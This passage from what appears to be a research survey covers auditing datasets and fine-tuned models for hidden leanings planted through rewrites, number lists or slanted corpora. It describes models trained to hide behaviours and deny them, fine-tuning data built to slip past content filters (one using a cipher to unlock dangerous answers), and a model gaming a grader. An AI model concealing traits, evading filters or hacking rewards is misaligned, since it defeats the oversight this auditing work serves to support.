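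Summed over 30 answers, the score separated the "harm" version from a model with no system prompt (AUC 0.94). GPT-4.1 was given the same answers and both candidate prompts, and did no better than chance (0.48). In a harder test with six possible prompts, the base model picked the right one from 30 answers 56% of the time, against 17% by guessing.

The main difficulty is that a description can raise the score for the wrong reason. Amram had to leave out the description of a helpful, harmless and honest assistant because it was the best fit for text from any trained assistant. A description that mentioned only "a hidden intention" perfectly separated the answers of a model prompted to love owls from those of a model with no prompt, though the owl-loving model had no hidden intention. The description mostly detected the presence of a system prompt. Comparing against a teacher with a neutral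 prompt, such as one about granite, would help to rule this out.

In this invented example, an auditor has 5,000 pairs of rewrites, each with one from a suspect teacher and one from a neutral teacher, and tries three descriptions of the writer. The figures are average scores per document.

| Description | Suspect rewrites | Neutral rewrites | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a helpful assistant | +2.10 | +2.08 | +0.02 |
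| Loves dolphins | −0.31 | −0.37 | +0.06 |
| Trusts officials | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0.00 |

If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 0.8, the standard error of their mean is $0.8/\sqrt{5000}\approx0.011$. The mean difference for dolphins is then more than five standard errors from zero, while the one for "helpful assistant" is less than two and could easily be chance. An auditor who looked only at the suspect rewrites would choose "helpful assistant" and rule out dolphins.

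SALVE can help to supply the list of candidates that the score needs. The auditor could run SALVE on half of the documents, then use the other half to score the prompts it finds. Separate halves matter because SALVE chooses the best of hundreds of prompts, and the winner will look better on the documents used to choose it than on others.

### From number lists to a real corpus

A model asked for a list of random numbers can write almost anything, so a leaning can easily affect its output. In the SALVE tests, adding the teacher's real prompt lowered the loss by more than a fifth. The source text determines most of the content of a faithful paraphrase, so the prompt would probably lower the loss much less there and be harder to find. Nobody seems to have tried SALVE on paraphrases like the dolphin-lover's. The preference data was real conversation, but Hu and colleagues used only the first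 20 tokens of each response.

For rewritten web pages, the auditor must also decide what to use as the request $x$. If the original page and the rewriting instructions are available, the auditor can use those. Without them, the best-fitting prompt for a set of soup recipes is likely to be an instruction to write soup recipes. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a single prompt may capture only a dataset's most obvious effects, and suggest dividing the data and finding a prompt for each part. Neutral rewrites are another way to avoid this problem. SALVE can work with preference pairs, so an auditor could enter the suspect rewrite as the preferred response and the neutral one as the rejected response, and their shared subject would mostly cancel out.

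Mixing in clean data makes a leaning harder to recover. When Hu and colleagues replaced part of each set of number lists with unbiased ones, SALVE began to name the animal at about the same share of biased lists at which student models began to prefer it. SALVE would therefore miss roughly the leanings that are too diluted for this kind of training to pass on, but another developer's training might pass on some that SALVE misses. Searching each supplier's documents separately would avoid some of the dilution.

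The proof requires the model that wrote the text, but the auditor may not know which model that was. In practice, a different model can be good enough. One small OLMo model selected the preference pairs, and SALVE also recovered the traits with models from other families. In Amram's test of the "harm" version against no prompt, Qwen's base model reached an AUC of 0.82 on text written by Olmo. Qwen's assistant model reached only 0.61, even with the exact system prompts, so a base model seems the better choice when the model that wrote the text is unknown.

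The filters in Amram's main test discarded 48% of the owl-lover's answers, for mentioning animals or nature among other reasons, and the remaining answers still differed clearly from a train-lover's. But when the teachers were also told not to mention their animal, the base model could no longer distinguish an owl-lover's prose from an eagle-lover's. Some of what it had detected was probably vocabulary that the filters had missed.

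Another round of rewriting can remove the trace. Hadley and Gultepe cite experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text destroyed the hidden signal. But Draganov and colleagues found that deliberately slanted data could keep its effect after paraphrasing, so a second rewrite by a neutral model doesn't reliably make a suspect corpus safe.

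## Testing a fine-tuned model and tracing its behaviour to the data

The most direct way to check a prompt or vector recovered from a dataset is to fine-tune one copy of the base model on the suspect documents and another on a control set, then compare the copies' answers, activations and weights. If the first copy behaves badly, the auditor can trace the behaviour to the documents responsible.

### The trial run

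Masud and Shefa (2026) ran a small trial of this kind in *Audit at the Precision You Deploy*. A teacher model with a preference for pandas and a neutral teacher continued the same 30,000 lists of numbers. Masud and Shefa fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 7,500 lists from each teacher and asked every copy for its favourite animal in 50 ways. The copies trained on the panda-preferring teacher's lists gave "panda" an average probability of about 55%, compared with 17% for those trained on the neutral teacher's lists.

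Two copies per group is a bare minimum, because results vary from one training run to the next. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and each group has $k$ copies, the standard error of the difference between the groups is at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/k}.$$

With $\sigma=5$ percentage points, the standard error is 5 points with two copies per group and 2.5 with eight. Asking more questions doesn't reduce this part of the error. The variation can be large. When Ye and colleagues retrained on their datasets with side effects, a third of the effects did not reappear. If there are enough suspect documents, each copy should train on a different sample of them, because Nief and colleagues found that a new batch of text from the same teacher can change the result more than retraining on the old batch.

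The format of a question can also affect whether a model reveals a leaning. In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained student models on written reasoning about maths and common-sense problems from a model that loved a particular animal. The students rarely named the animal when asked in the usual way, but did so more often when the prompt told them to reason first and put the answer between tags, as in the training data. An auditor should therefore ask each question in several formats, including that of the suspect documents.

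Even how a developer stores the weights can change the outcome. Developers often compress a finished model by rounding its weights from 16 bits to 4, which is called quantization. Masud and Shefa compressed their copies with two common methods, HQQ and NF4, whose rounding errors were almost the same size. They also trained two copies on text that openly praised pandas, and stopped training when the preference was about as strong as in the copies trained on numbers. The table gives the probability of "panda" in per cent for each training run, except for the controls, which are averaged.

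| Stored weights | Neutral controls | Trained on the panda-lover's numbers | Trained on open praise of pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 17.3 | 53.1 and 55.8 | 50.8 and 51.2 |
| 4-bit, HQQ | 16.9 | 60.9 and 66.9 | 50.0 and 51.6 |
| 4-bit, NF4 | 18.1 | 27.9 and 29.5 | 53.0 and 51.3 |

Relative to the controls, the preference learned from numbers grew under HQQ and fell to less than a third of its 16-bit strength under NF4, while the openly taught preference hardly changed. Both compression methods preserved over 99% of the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights, so an auditor could not have predicted the difference by inspecting the weights. The experiment covered only one animal in one model, but the auditor should still test the model in the compressed form that users will get, since this takes little effort.

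### Agents that question the model

A trial run can show a leaning only if somebody asks a question that brings it out. *AuditBench* measures how well an AI agent can find such questions without a hint. Its 56 test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and then trained not to admit it. Some flatter every user, some favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some give only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic. The agent, a small Claude model, questioned each test model at length and then listed ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if any guess was right.

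With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best extra tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many different openings, which the test model continued as plain text, outside the chat format. Letting the agent do the same without the helper made no difference, partly because it did not use this option in two thirds of the runs. Tools that read the model's activations did worse than the best questioning tools.

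Success depended heavily on how the researchers had created the behaviour. Plain-text continuation worked in over 80% of runs on models trained on documents that described the behaviour. On models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A slanted corpus resembles the harder case in that it usually demonstrates a leaning without describing it, but the auditor's own trial copy has had no training against confession.

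Agents also overlooked evidence they already had. One behaviour was to become steadily more enthusiastic during a conversation. Summaries of test conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for ordinary flattery and gave the wrong answer. A larger model than the one in these tests might do better.

All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tested an agent on five harmless datasets as well as eight designed to pass content filters but make a model harmful. It also gave the agent much more to work with: the training data, and the model before and after fine-tuning. The agent audited each dataset 20 times, rating the risk from 0 to 10 each time. The table shows how often it flagged the harmful datasets at thresholds set to allow different false-positive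 rates.

| What the agent could use | No false positives | 1% | 5% | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| The dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| The dataset and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| The same, plus a harm test adapted to the dataset | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

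Questioning the original and fine-tuned models without seeing the data was almost useless. The harmful models behaved normally unless they were prompted in a particular way, and the clue to how was in the data. In one case the agent read three training examples written in a cipher, worked out the cipher, and used it to ask both models a dangerous question. The original model gave a confused reply, while the fine-tuned model answered the question.

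The headline detection rate of 56.2% depends on allowing one false alarm. Only 100 audits were of harmless datasets, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm, and the detection rate falls to 6.2% if none is allowed. The adapted harm test gives a steadier result. Some false alarms may also have been justified, because fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards.

One of the eight harmful datasets consisted of number lists from a misaligned teacher model. Egler and colleagues report that it was among the hardest to recognise from the data alone, along with ciphers and a dataset in which only 1% of the examples were harmful. Auditors can't tell from number lists what to ask the fine-tuned model, so comparing the models' internals becomes more attractive.

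### What changed inside the model

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model before and after fine-tuning on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text, which had nothing to do with the training subject. At each of the first five tokens they averaged the difference in activations at the middle layer:

$$\bar\delta_j=\operatorname{mean}_x\big[h_j^{\text{tuned}}(x)-h_j^{\text{original}}(x)\big].$$

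They then converted $\bar\delta_j$ into the words it most resembled. For a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number lists, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". They also added $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered Qwen model mentioned a "cozy cat coffee".

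An agent given these results and allowed five prompts identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning for 91% of 33 models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. Most of the models had learned false facts, a guessing game or bad advice, and only one had learned its preference from number lists, so the 91% is weak evidence that the agent can find hidden leanings in general. The cat result is still striking because the agent named the preference without asking the model any questions.

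The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. If every training document shares a concept, the model can lower its loss by keeping that concept active all the time. Mixing 4,000 ordinary web pages into 40,000 training documents weakened the trace considerably, and mixing the two in equal amounts made the agents fail. Broad training of the kind that turns a base model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. A developer's finished model may therefore have a leaning that this comparison would miss.

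In a trial run, the auditor chooses the training mixture and can train on the suspect documents alone. But if those documents are soup recipes, the strongest trace in the model will be of their topic. Comparing the suspect copy with the control copy, instead of with the original model, should remove most of the topic's effect and leave whatever the suspect rewriter added. Nobody seems to have tried this on faithful paraphrases. The auditor would also need a behavioural test to confirm any difference in activations. Under HQQ compression, the panda direction in Masud and Shefa's student models kept up to 98% of its 16-bit strength, although the models' answers changed.

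### The direction that several updates share

Egan and colleagues compare weights instead. Their method, STIFLE, requires several datasets on different tasks from one teacher, but the auditor doesn't need to know the trait or have a neutral teacher. The auditor fine-tunes the same base model separately on each of the $m$ datasets and records the change in weights, $\Delta_j=\theta_j-\theta_{\text{base}}$. Each task teaches different skills, so most of the change differs between datasets. If the teacher favours owls whatever the task, the part of the change that carries this preference should be much the same for every dataset.

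Averaging the updates isn't enough to find that part, because the skills are larger and may dominate the average. STIFLE also divides by how much the updates disagree:

$$\bar\Delta=\frac1m\sum_j\Delta_j,\qquad S=\frac1m\sum_j(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)(\Delta_j-\bar\Delta)^\top,\qquad \hat u=\frac{S^{-1}\bar\Delta}{\lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert}.$$

An invented example has four datasets and only two directions. The four updates measure 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1 along the trait direction, and 2, 2, 6 and 6 along the skill direction. Their average is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so it points mostly at the skill. The variances are 0.01 and 4. Dividing each average by the variance in that direction gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the estimate $\hat u$ points almost exactly at the trait.

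The proof defines the inconsistency of a direction as its variance divided by the square of its average. Up to a small error, the share of $\hat u$ that points away from the trait is at most

$$\left(\frac{\rho_{\text{trait}}}{\rho_{\text{skill}}}\right)^2,$$

where $\rho_{\text{trait}}$ is the trait's inconsistency and $\rho_{\text{skill}}$ is that of the most consistent skill. This holds if the trait pushes every update the same way and more evenly than any skill does, if datasets that exercise a skill more don't also carry more of the trait, and if whatever is peculiar to a single dataset cancels out in the average.

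Egan and colleagues tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B with nine animals and ten tasks, including number lists, code, lists of minerals and summaries of news stories. The summaries are the closest to a real corpus, but they gave erratic results. After summaries that mentioned the animal were removed, students of a model that favoured whales still named the whale almost every time, while students of a model that favoured giraffes showed no preference.

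For each task, they computed $\hat u$ from the other nine and removed some of that direction from the task's own update:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta-\alpha\,(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u.$$

In every case, some value of $\alpha$ up to 1 eliminated the preference with almost no loss of skill at the task, although there was no suitable measure of skill for code. Larger values can reveal what the trait is. With $\alpha$ between about 5 and 8, the model began to mention the animal when answering questions such as what the capital of France is. At higher values it wrote nonsense.

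This works even though any $\alpha$ above 1 reverses the direction, which might be expected to make the model dislike owls. The model named owls both as its favourite animal and as its least favourite, so perhaps the direction has as much to do with mentioning owls as with liking them.

Egan and colleagues warn that the estimator always returns some direction, even when there is no trait to find. This happens because nine updates to about 20 million adjustable weights nearly always have a direction along which they all agree exactly. That direction might be a shared habit of giving short answers, so the auditor has to amplify it and see whether the model's attitudes change or only its competence. Running STIFLE on datasets from a neutral teacher would show what it returns when there is no trait, but Egan and colleagues don't report doing so. If neutral versions of the same datasets exist,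 a simpler way to cancel the skills is to subtract the control's update from each suspect update and average the differences.

A leaning that appears only in some subjects violates the first assumption. For example, a rewriter might trust officials in news reports but have no occasion to in recipes. Egan and colleagues argue that a trait that transfers unevenly is less of a threat because a student won't show it reliably. That is reasonable for a trait like preferring a particular animal, but overconfidence could do a lot of harm even if it were confined to medical text.

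### Why a test can be right about one trait and wrong about another

It would save effort to know before training whether a trait will transfer. Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, studied a score for this called coverage. It compares the student's very first training step, $d_0$, with the change in weights that gave the teacher its trait:

$$\text{coverage}=\cos(d_0,\;\theta_{\text{teacher}}-\theta_{\text{start}}).$$

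In a toy setting, the teacher was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits. Students with the same starting weights saw only random noise and learned to match some of the teacher's spare outputs, yet many of them ended up recognising digits. Across 54 kinds of noise, coverage almost perfectly separated the conditions that passed on the ability from those that didn't (AUC 0.997).

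Madl then tested language models. A teacher model learned to favour one word, such as "seven", and a student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities with "seven" left out of the loss. In a small Pythia model, the student's probability of saying "seven" still rose from under 0.01% to about 50%. The student picked up the preference through words such as "eight" and "nine", which are entangled with "seven" in the way Zur and colleagues described. Separately trained models have similar entanglements, so a student with different starting weights acquired the preference just as well, although its coverage was only a quarter as high. An auditor who took low coverage as a sign of safety would have been wrong in all eight such comparisons.

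On 50 words per model, coverage had an AUC of 0.94 for Pythia-1B and 0.49 for a Qwen model. Changing the starting weights lowered coverage without lowering transfer, so despite the high Pythia figure, coverage was not measuring what caused the preference. Madl concludes that no screen run before training has been validated for any language-model trait in the study.

Testing after training worked much better for single words. The auditor looks for the words whose probability has risen most compared with students of neutral teachers, and this detected the trained preferences with an AUC above 0.99. A similar scan of an ordinary model, OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, found that the words whose probability had risen most over the base model included "always", "usually", "generally" and "avoid", which would be relevant to auditing a corpus for hedging or overconfidence.

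Sycophancy was harder to trace. Madl measured it as the increase in agreement with false claims minus the increase in agreement with true ones, so a model that just says "yes" more often scores zero. Students acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy even when the training loss excluded words such as "yes" and "wrong". The scan flagged such a student as unusual, but the flagged words didn't explain the behaviour, and editing them in the output layer didn't change it. Sycophancy that appears only in response to a secret phrase was even harder to detect, because ordinary test questions never triggered it.

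These students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, on prompts that still contained the factual claims, so the trait was less hidden than it would be in a corpus of unrelated text. There too, a test's success at finding a planted favourite word is probably poor evidence that it will find flattery.

### From the behaviour back to the documents

Once a trained model misbehaves, the auditor has examples of the behaviour, which were not available before training. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a 2026 study from the interpretability company Goodfire, used such examples to trace a problem that nobody had planted. OLMo 2 7B had learned to refuse harmful requests. After further training on preference data, it still refused most of them, but often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words.

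The researchers collected 150 requests that the earlier version refused and the later one answered. They ran both responses through the earlier version and subtracted the average activations for the refusal from those for the answer. Averaged over the requests, this gives a vector $b$ for the change in behaviour. They then scored each training example $k$, with request $x_k$, by

$$\cos\big(b,\;a(x_k,\text{preferred})-a(x_k,\text{rejected})\big).$$

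A persona vector is derived from a description of a trait, whereas $b$ is derived from cases in which the model changed. In most of the highest-scoring examples, the request was explicit or insulting, and the preferred response complied while the rejected one refused. These requests often included detailed instructions about tone and format.

A high score shows only a resemblance, so Goodfire edited the data and trained again. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring examples, about 8% of the total, cut the harmful behaviour by 63% without hurting general performance. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the highest-scoring examples cut it by 78%, with a small loss in maths. Twenty models had written the responses, and dropping the data from the worst four cut the behaviour by 84%. Those four probably account for far more than 30,000 examples, so the larger reduction doesn't prove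 that dropping sources is more efficient. It does suggest that it's worth recording which model wrote each response.

When 30,000 examples were removed, the probe did better than both a judge that compared the toxicity of the two responses and a gradient-based method. Both did better than the probe when the fewest examples were removed. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with the judge, and retraining the model costs extra in each case.

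Most of the examples the probe found would look suspicious to any reader, though the dolphin paraphrases would not. If a leaning is spread thinly over thousands of documents, there may also be no small set of responsible documents to remove. For a corpus of rewrites, the auditor could instead replace one rewriter's documents with neutral rewrites of the same sources, train again, and see whether the behaviour goes away. Replacing a random set of documents of the same size would serve as the control.

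Goodfire also tried to find changes without starting from a known behaviour. The researchers compared changes in the model's answers to ordinary chat prompts with the differences in randomly chosen training examples, then grouped the ones that matched. One group contained harmful requests that the model had begun to answer. Others reflected changes in formatting and longer greetings. The researchers don't claim that this method would have revealed the role of the formatting instructions, so somebody would still have had to investigate the group of harmful requests by hand.

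Developers can also look for problems while training is still under way. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts, which become part of the model's training data. For Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Claude model summarised several hundred thousand of these attempts and rated how surprising or worrying each one was, and researchers read summaries at many points during training. In about 0.1% of the attempts, the model speculated about how to satisfy the grader in ways that departed from what the task asked for. A person who read 300 random attempts would have had a 74% chance of seeing none of these.

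Opus 4.8 showed a tenth as much overconfidence as its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in one of Anthropic's tests. But successive releases differ in many ways, so comparing them can't identify which data caused an improvement or a fault. To find that out, a developer has to train the same model again with only the suspect data changed.

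## Auditing a whole pre-training corpus

An auditor can score every document in a fine-tuning set and train a trial model on the result, but a pre-training corpus can contain billions of documents. At that size, even a good test produces more false alarms than anyone could check, and running a thorough judge model can cost more than the training itself.

### Ten thousand documents in a billion

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents and 10,000 of them are slanted. An auditor has a test with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, which is better than most of the tests described so far. It flags 9,000 slanted documents and about 10 million clean ones, so the share of flags that are correct is

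$$\frac{9{,}000}{9{,}000+9{,}999{,}900}\approx 0.0009,$$

or about one in 1,100. Someone who spent a minute on each flag would need more than 80 years of full-time work to find the 9,000.

For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one clean document in 111,000. To be 95% sure that the rate is that low, the auditor would have to run the test on some 330,000 documents known to be clean and get no false positives.

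A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If it had the same error rates but independent errors, it would reduce the flagged documents to 8,100 slanted ones and about 100,000 clean ones. A third such test would leave about 7,300 slanted and 1,000 clean. But real tests tend to share mistakes. For example, two judges that both treat breezy prose as a sign of slant will flag many of the same harmless recipes.

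False alarms matter less if the auditor only wants to remove the slanted documents. Deleting everything the first test flags would remove 1% of the corpus, including 90% of the slanted text. But the false alarms may be concentrated in one kind of writing, such as blunt advice, and deleting them would then create a new leaning.

Pooling the flags doesn't help with such a rare leaning either. The 10,000 slanted documents add about 8,900 flags to the 10 million that a clean corpus would produce. If the false positive rate were actually 1.001% instead of 1%, clean documents would add 10,000 flags. Pooling helps when a leaning affects a large share of the documents, as a rewriter's habits do.

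### The price of scoring a trillion tokens

The corpus that Minder and colleagues used had about 1,000 tokens per document. At that length, a billion documents contain roughly a trillion tokens. The table estimates the cost of scoring every document once.

| Scorer | Price | Cost for a trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 100 million weights, on rented processors | $3.39 per hour | about $1,900 |
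| GPT-6 Luna, a small language model | $0.10 per million tokens | $100,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, run in batches | $4 per million tokens | $4 million |
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, standard rate | $8 per million tokens | $8 million |

The first row is a rough calculation. A model does about two arithmetic operations per weight for each token, or $2\times10^{20}$ in total. An H100, a processor widely used for AI, would take about 560 hours at $10^{14}$ operations a second, roughly a tenth of its rated speed. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a page on a processor rental company's site, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a median of $3.39. Running the classifier could therefore cost from $1,100 to $6,700, plus the cost of labelling its training examples.

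The other prices come from OpenAI's price lists and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, and they cover only reading. Output from either large model costs $40 per million tokens, so a 100-token explanation of each verdict would add $4 million at the standard rate. Judging a billion documents would cost $27 million at the rate Desai and colleagues paid for their judge. Most of that would probably pay for reasoning, since reading alone would cost about $2 million at the judge's current price.

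Developers already use small classifiers at this scale. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes one that rated web pages for educational value and selected 1.3 trillion tokens. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer account of the same project, mentions a less strict selection of 5.4 trillion. Educational value is much easier to detect than a slight excess of confidence, though, because it is visible in a single page.

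Having a large judge label 10,000 random documents to train a small classifier would cost only about $80 at the standard rate.

Reading a whole corpus with a large judge can cost more than pre-training a small model. *Alignment Pretraining* trained each of its 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens. Each model took around 20,000 H100 hours, which would cost about $68,000 at the median rental price. Reading the same text with GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $4.4 million, enough for more than 60 training runs. An auditor who suspects one part of a corpus could therefore pre-train small models with and without it and compare their behaviour, although a small model may not pick up what a large one would.

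### Political leaning in the OLMo 2 corpora

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, audited the training data of OLMo 2 and the pre-training data of two other open models, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They sampled 200,000 to 300,000 documents from each pre-training corpus using reservoir sampling, which reads a corpus once while keeping a fixed number $N$ of documents. After the first $N$, document number $i$ enters the sample with probability $N/i$ and replaces a random member. Every document has the same chance of selection, even if the corpus size is unknown at the start.

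A 70-billion-parameter Llama model then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. In Dolma, the main OLMo 2 corpus, it labelled 4.2% left and 1.5% right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, from 2.3 to 1 in Falcon's corpus to about 12 to 1 in the example conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2. A first sample of 100,000 documents from Dolma gave almost the same percentages as a second one twice as large, so an auditor can estimate the political leaning of a corpus from a tiny fraction of it.

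A stable estimate can still be biased by the classifier's errors. Ceron and colleagues tested the classifier on news articles that experts had labelled. It found 66% of the left-leaning articles and 66% of the right-leaning ones, and 65% of its "left" labels and 72% of its "right" labels were correct. It also labelled 14.1% of the neutral articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning, a ratio of 2.6 to 1, which is close to the 2.8 to 1 it gave for Dolma. Most web pages aren't political, so the classifier must make far fewer mistakes on them than on news. But if it mislabelled even a few per cent of neutral pages in the same proportions, those errors could account for much of the imbalance.

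Ceron and colleagues also estimated the imbalance without the classifier, by counting pages from news outlets with a known leaning. They gave right-leaning outlets extra weight because their list contained fewer of them. Left-leaning outlets supplied 59.3% of the weighted total in Dolma and 65.3% in Dolmino, the smaller corpus for the final stage of OLMo 2's pre-training. This supports the direction of the imbalance the classifier found, but the left-to-right ratio in Dolma is only about 1.5 to 1. The count also leaves out blogs, which supplied much of the political text.

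They then compared the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as expanding the welfare state or restricting migration. Each model responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, 2,160 times per statement in varied wordings. With $A$ agreements and $D$ disagreements, its stance on a statement was

$$S=\frac{A-D}{A+D},$$

and they scored each corpus in the same way from the numbers of documents that supported and opposed a policy. Across the issues, the stances of models and datasets had an average correlation of 0.87.

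The correlation of 0.87 is limited evidence that the training data caused the models' stances. It is based on only eight issues, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1. The stances of the pre-training corpora also correlated with one another at 0.97 or more, so Pythia's answers would match Falcon's data about as well as Pythia's own data. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish causality.

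### State-controlled media in Chinese web text

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a corpus for a known kind of text and then trained a model on that text. They started with about 730,000 Chinese news articles. Most were newspaper articles scripted by the central government, and the rest came from an app that teaches users approved political content.

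The researchers looked for copies of these articles among the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open corpus of web text. They represented each document by how often every sequence of five words occurs in it. If $a_g$ and $b_g$ are the counts of sequence $g$ in two documents, their similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_g a_g b_g}{\sqrt{\sum_g a_g^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_g b_g^2}}.$$

Two documents counted as a match if their overlap in five-word sequences was at least 0.2. The threshold is low because web pages also contain menus and advertisements, but people writing independently rarely share many such sequences.

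Over 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is about 41 times as many documents as CulturaX has from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular leaders or political institutions, the match rate ranged from 3% to 24%. The average over the whole corpus does not show how much of the text on these subjects came from the state.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest came from elsewhere on the web, where people had copied or quoted the articles. An auditor who checked only those government and news sites would have missed most of the material.

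To test how such text affects a model, Waight and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it answered more favourably about China's government than the original model in almost 80% of comparisons. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a smaller effect, and random Chinese web pages also had some effect.

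The 6,400 articles were undiluted and came at the end of training, so the experiment doesn't show what the same number would do if they were scattered through a corpus of a billion documents. The evidence about commercial models is indirect. Given the first ten words of phrases typical of state-coordinated media, the models completed between 3% and almost 10% correctly, so the text was probably in their training data. Human raters compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, and judged the Chinese ones more favourable to the government 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions unrelated to China.

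Matching works here because the auditor already has the suspect articles and the copies preserve their wording. A model that rephrased one of these web pages would leave few five-word sequences intact, though it might keep the article's favourable account of events. The auditor therefore has to search the pages before a model rephrases them.

### How much text it takes, and at what stage

In two sets of experiments, researchers pre-trained models from scratch on altered text. *Alignment Pretraining* added model-written documents about AI systems facing a choice between a safe action and a harmful one. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each model thousands of similar choices.

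| Training data | Harmful choices, topics the added documents covered | Harmful choices, other topics |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Corpus without most text about AI | 31% | 22% |
| With 1% of documents about harmful AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With 1% of documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

One percent of the corpus was enough to change the model's answers greatly, but only for the better. The documents about harmful AIs raised the rate of harmful choices by 6 percentage points on the topics they covered and had no effect elsewhere. After both models received the same fine-tuning, the one trained on these documents made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on the ordinary corpus. The ordinary corpus already contained many stories about dangerous machines, which may be why adding more made little difference. The researchers trained only one model per condition,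 so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

Adding about 500 million tokens of text in the last tenth of training changed the base models' answers more than spreading ten times that amount over the whole run. After fine-tuning, however, the model trained on the good examples throughout made slightly fewer harmful choices (13%) than one trained on them only at the very end (15%).

Minder and colleagues found a larger advantage for starting early. They inserted first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens each, into a tenth of the documents, which added only 0.55% to the training text. When the reflections appeared throughout pre-training, the finished model followed the list of values more closely and chose better in moral dilemmas that the reflections hadn't covered. When they appeared only in the final stage, the model did not improve on those dilemmas, although it did become better at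 resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers. On the dilemmas, starting early gave an advantage of about 4 points for a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 19 points for one with 3 billion.

The two studies used different texts and tests, so neither shows when in training a model is most likely to acquire a leaning. An auditor should sample each stage of training separately, and examine each document from the final stage more closely, because that stage is short and a few hundred million tokens there can have a visible effect.

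In both studies, the added text openly expressed the values in question. A spot check of 300 random documents would probably have found some of it. The results show that a small share of a corpus can matter, but not that a hidden leaning survives pre-training.

### Reading traits from an early checkpoint

An auditor of a pre-training corpus has no base model whose activations could be used to screen the data. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* suggests a partial remedy. The paper examines copies of OLMo-3-7B saved at 17 points during pre-training. Because an unfinished model doesn't follow instructions, the researchers described a character ("Alex operates with intent to cause harm..."), had the model continue the story, and compared its activations with those for a harmless character.

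A persona vector extracted after 0.22% of pre-training could already steer the finished assistant towards the trait, although its similarity to the final vector was only about 0.3. "Evil" reached nearly its full steering effect after about 12 billion tokens, while humour had barely emerged by the end of pre-training. The method needs a model that can write coherent text, so the vectors may form before the method can detect them.

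A developer could therefore train for a short time, compute the vectors, and use them to screen the rest of the corpus before spending most of the money. Nobody seems to have tested whether this would find a slanted source. The auditor would have to compare the projections of suspect and neutral text, as with a finished model, because any model that can write a convincing villain will have an "evil" vector. The method would not work for humour.

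### Hidden traces in pre-training

The evidence for leanings that no reader can see comes from much smaller experiments.

| Source | What the model trained on | Could a reader see the leaning? |
|---|---|---|
| *Alignment Pretraining* | 550 billion tokens, from scratch | Yes |
| Minder and colleagues | 100 or 500 billion tokens, from scratch | Yes |
| Waight and colleagues | Up to 64,000 articles, added to a finished model | Yes |
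| Gisler and colleagues | 10,000 paraphrases, in fine-tuning | No |

No one seems to have pre-trained a model on faithful paraphrases by a slanted rewriter. Until recently there were two reasons to expect little effect from doing so. Subliminal learning seemed to work only when the teacher and student shared a base model, and in some experiments it disappeared when training changed all the weights, as pre-training does.

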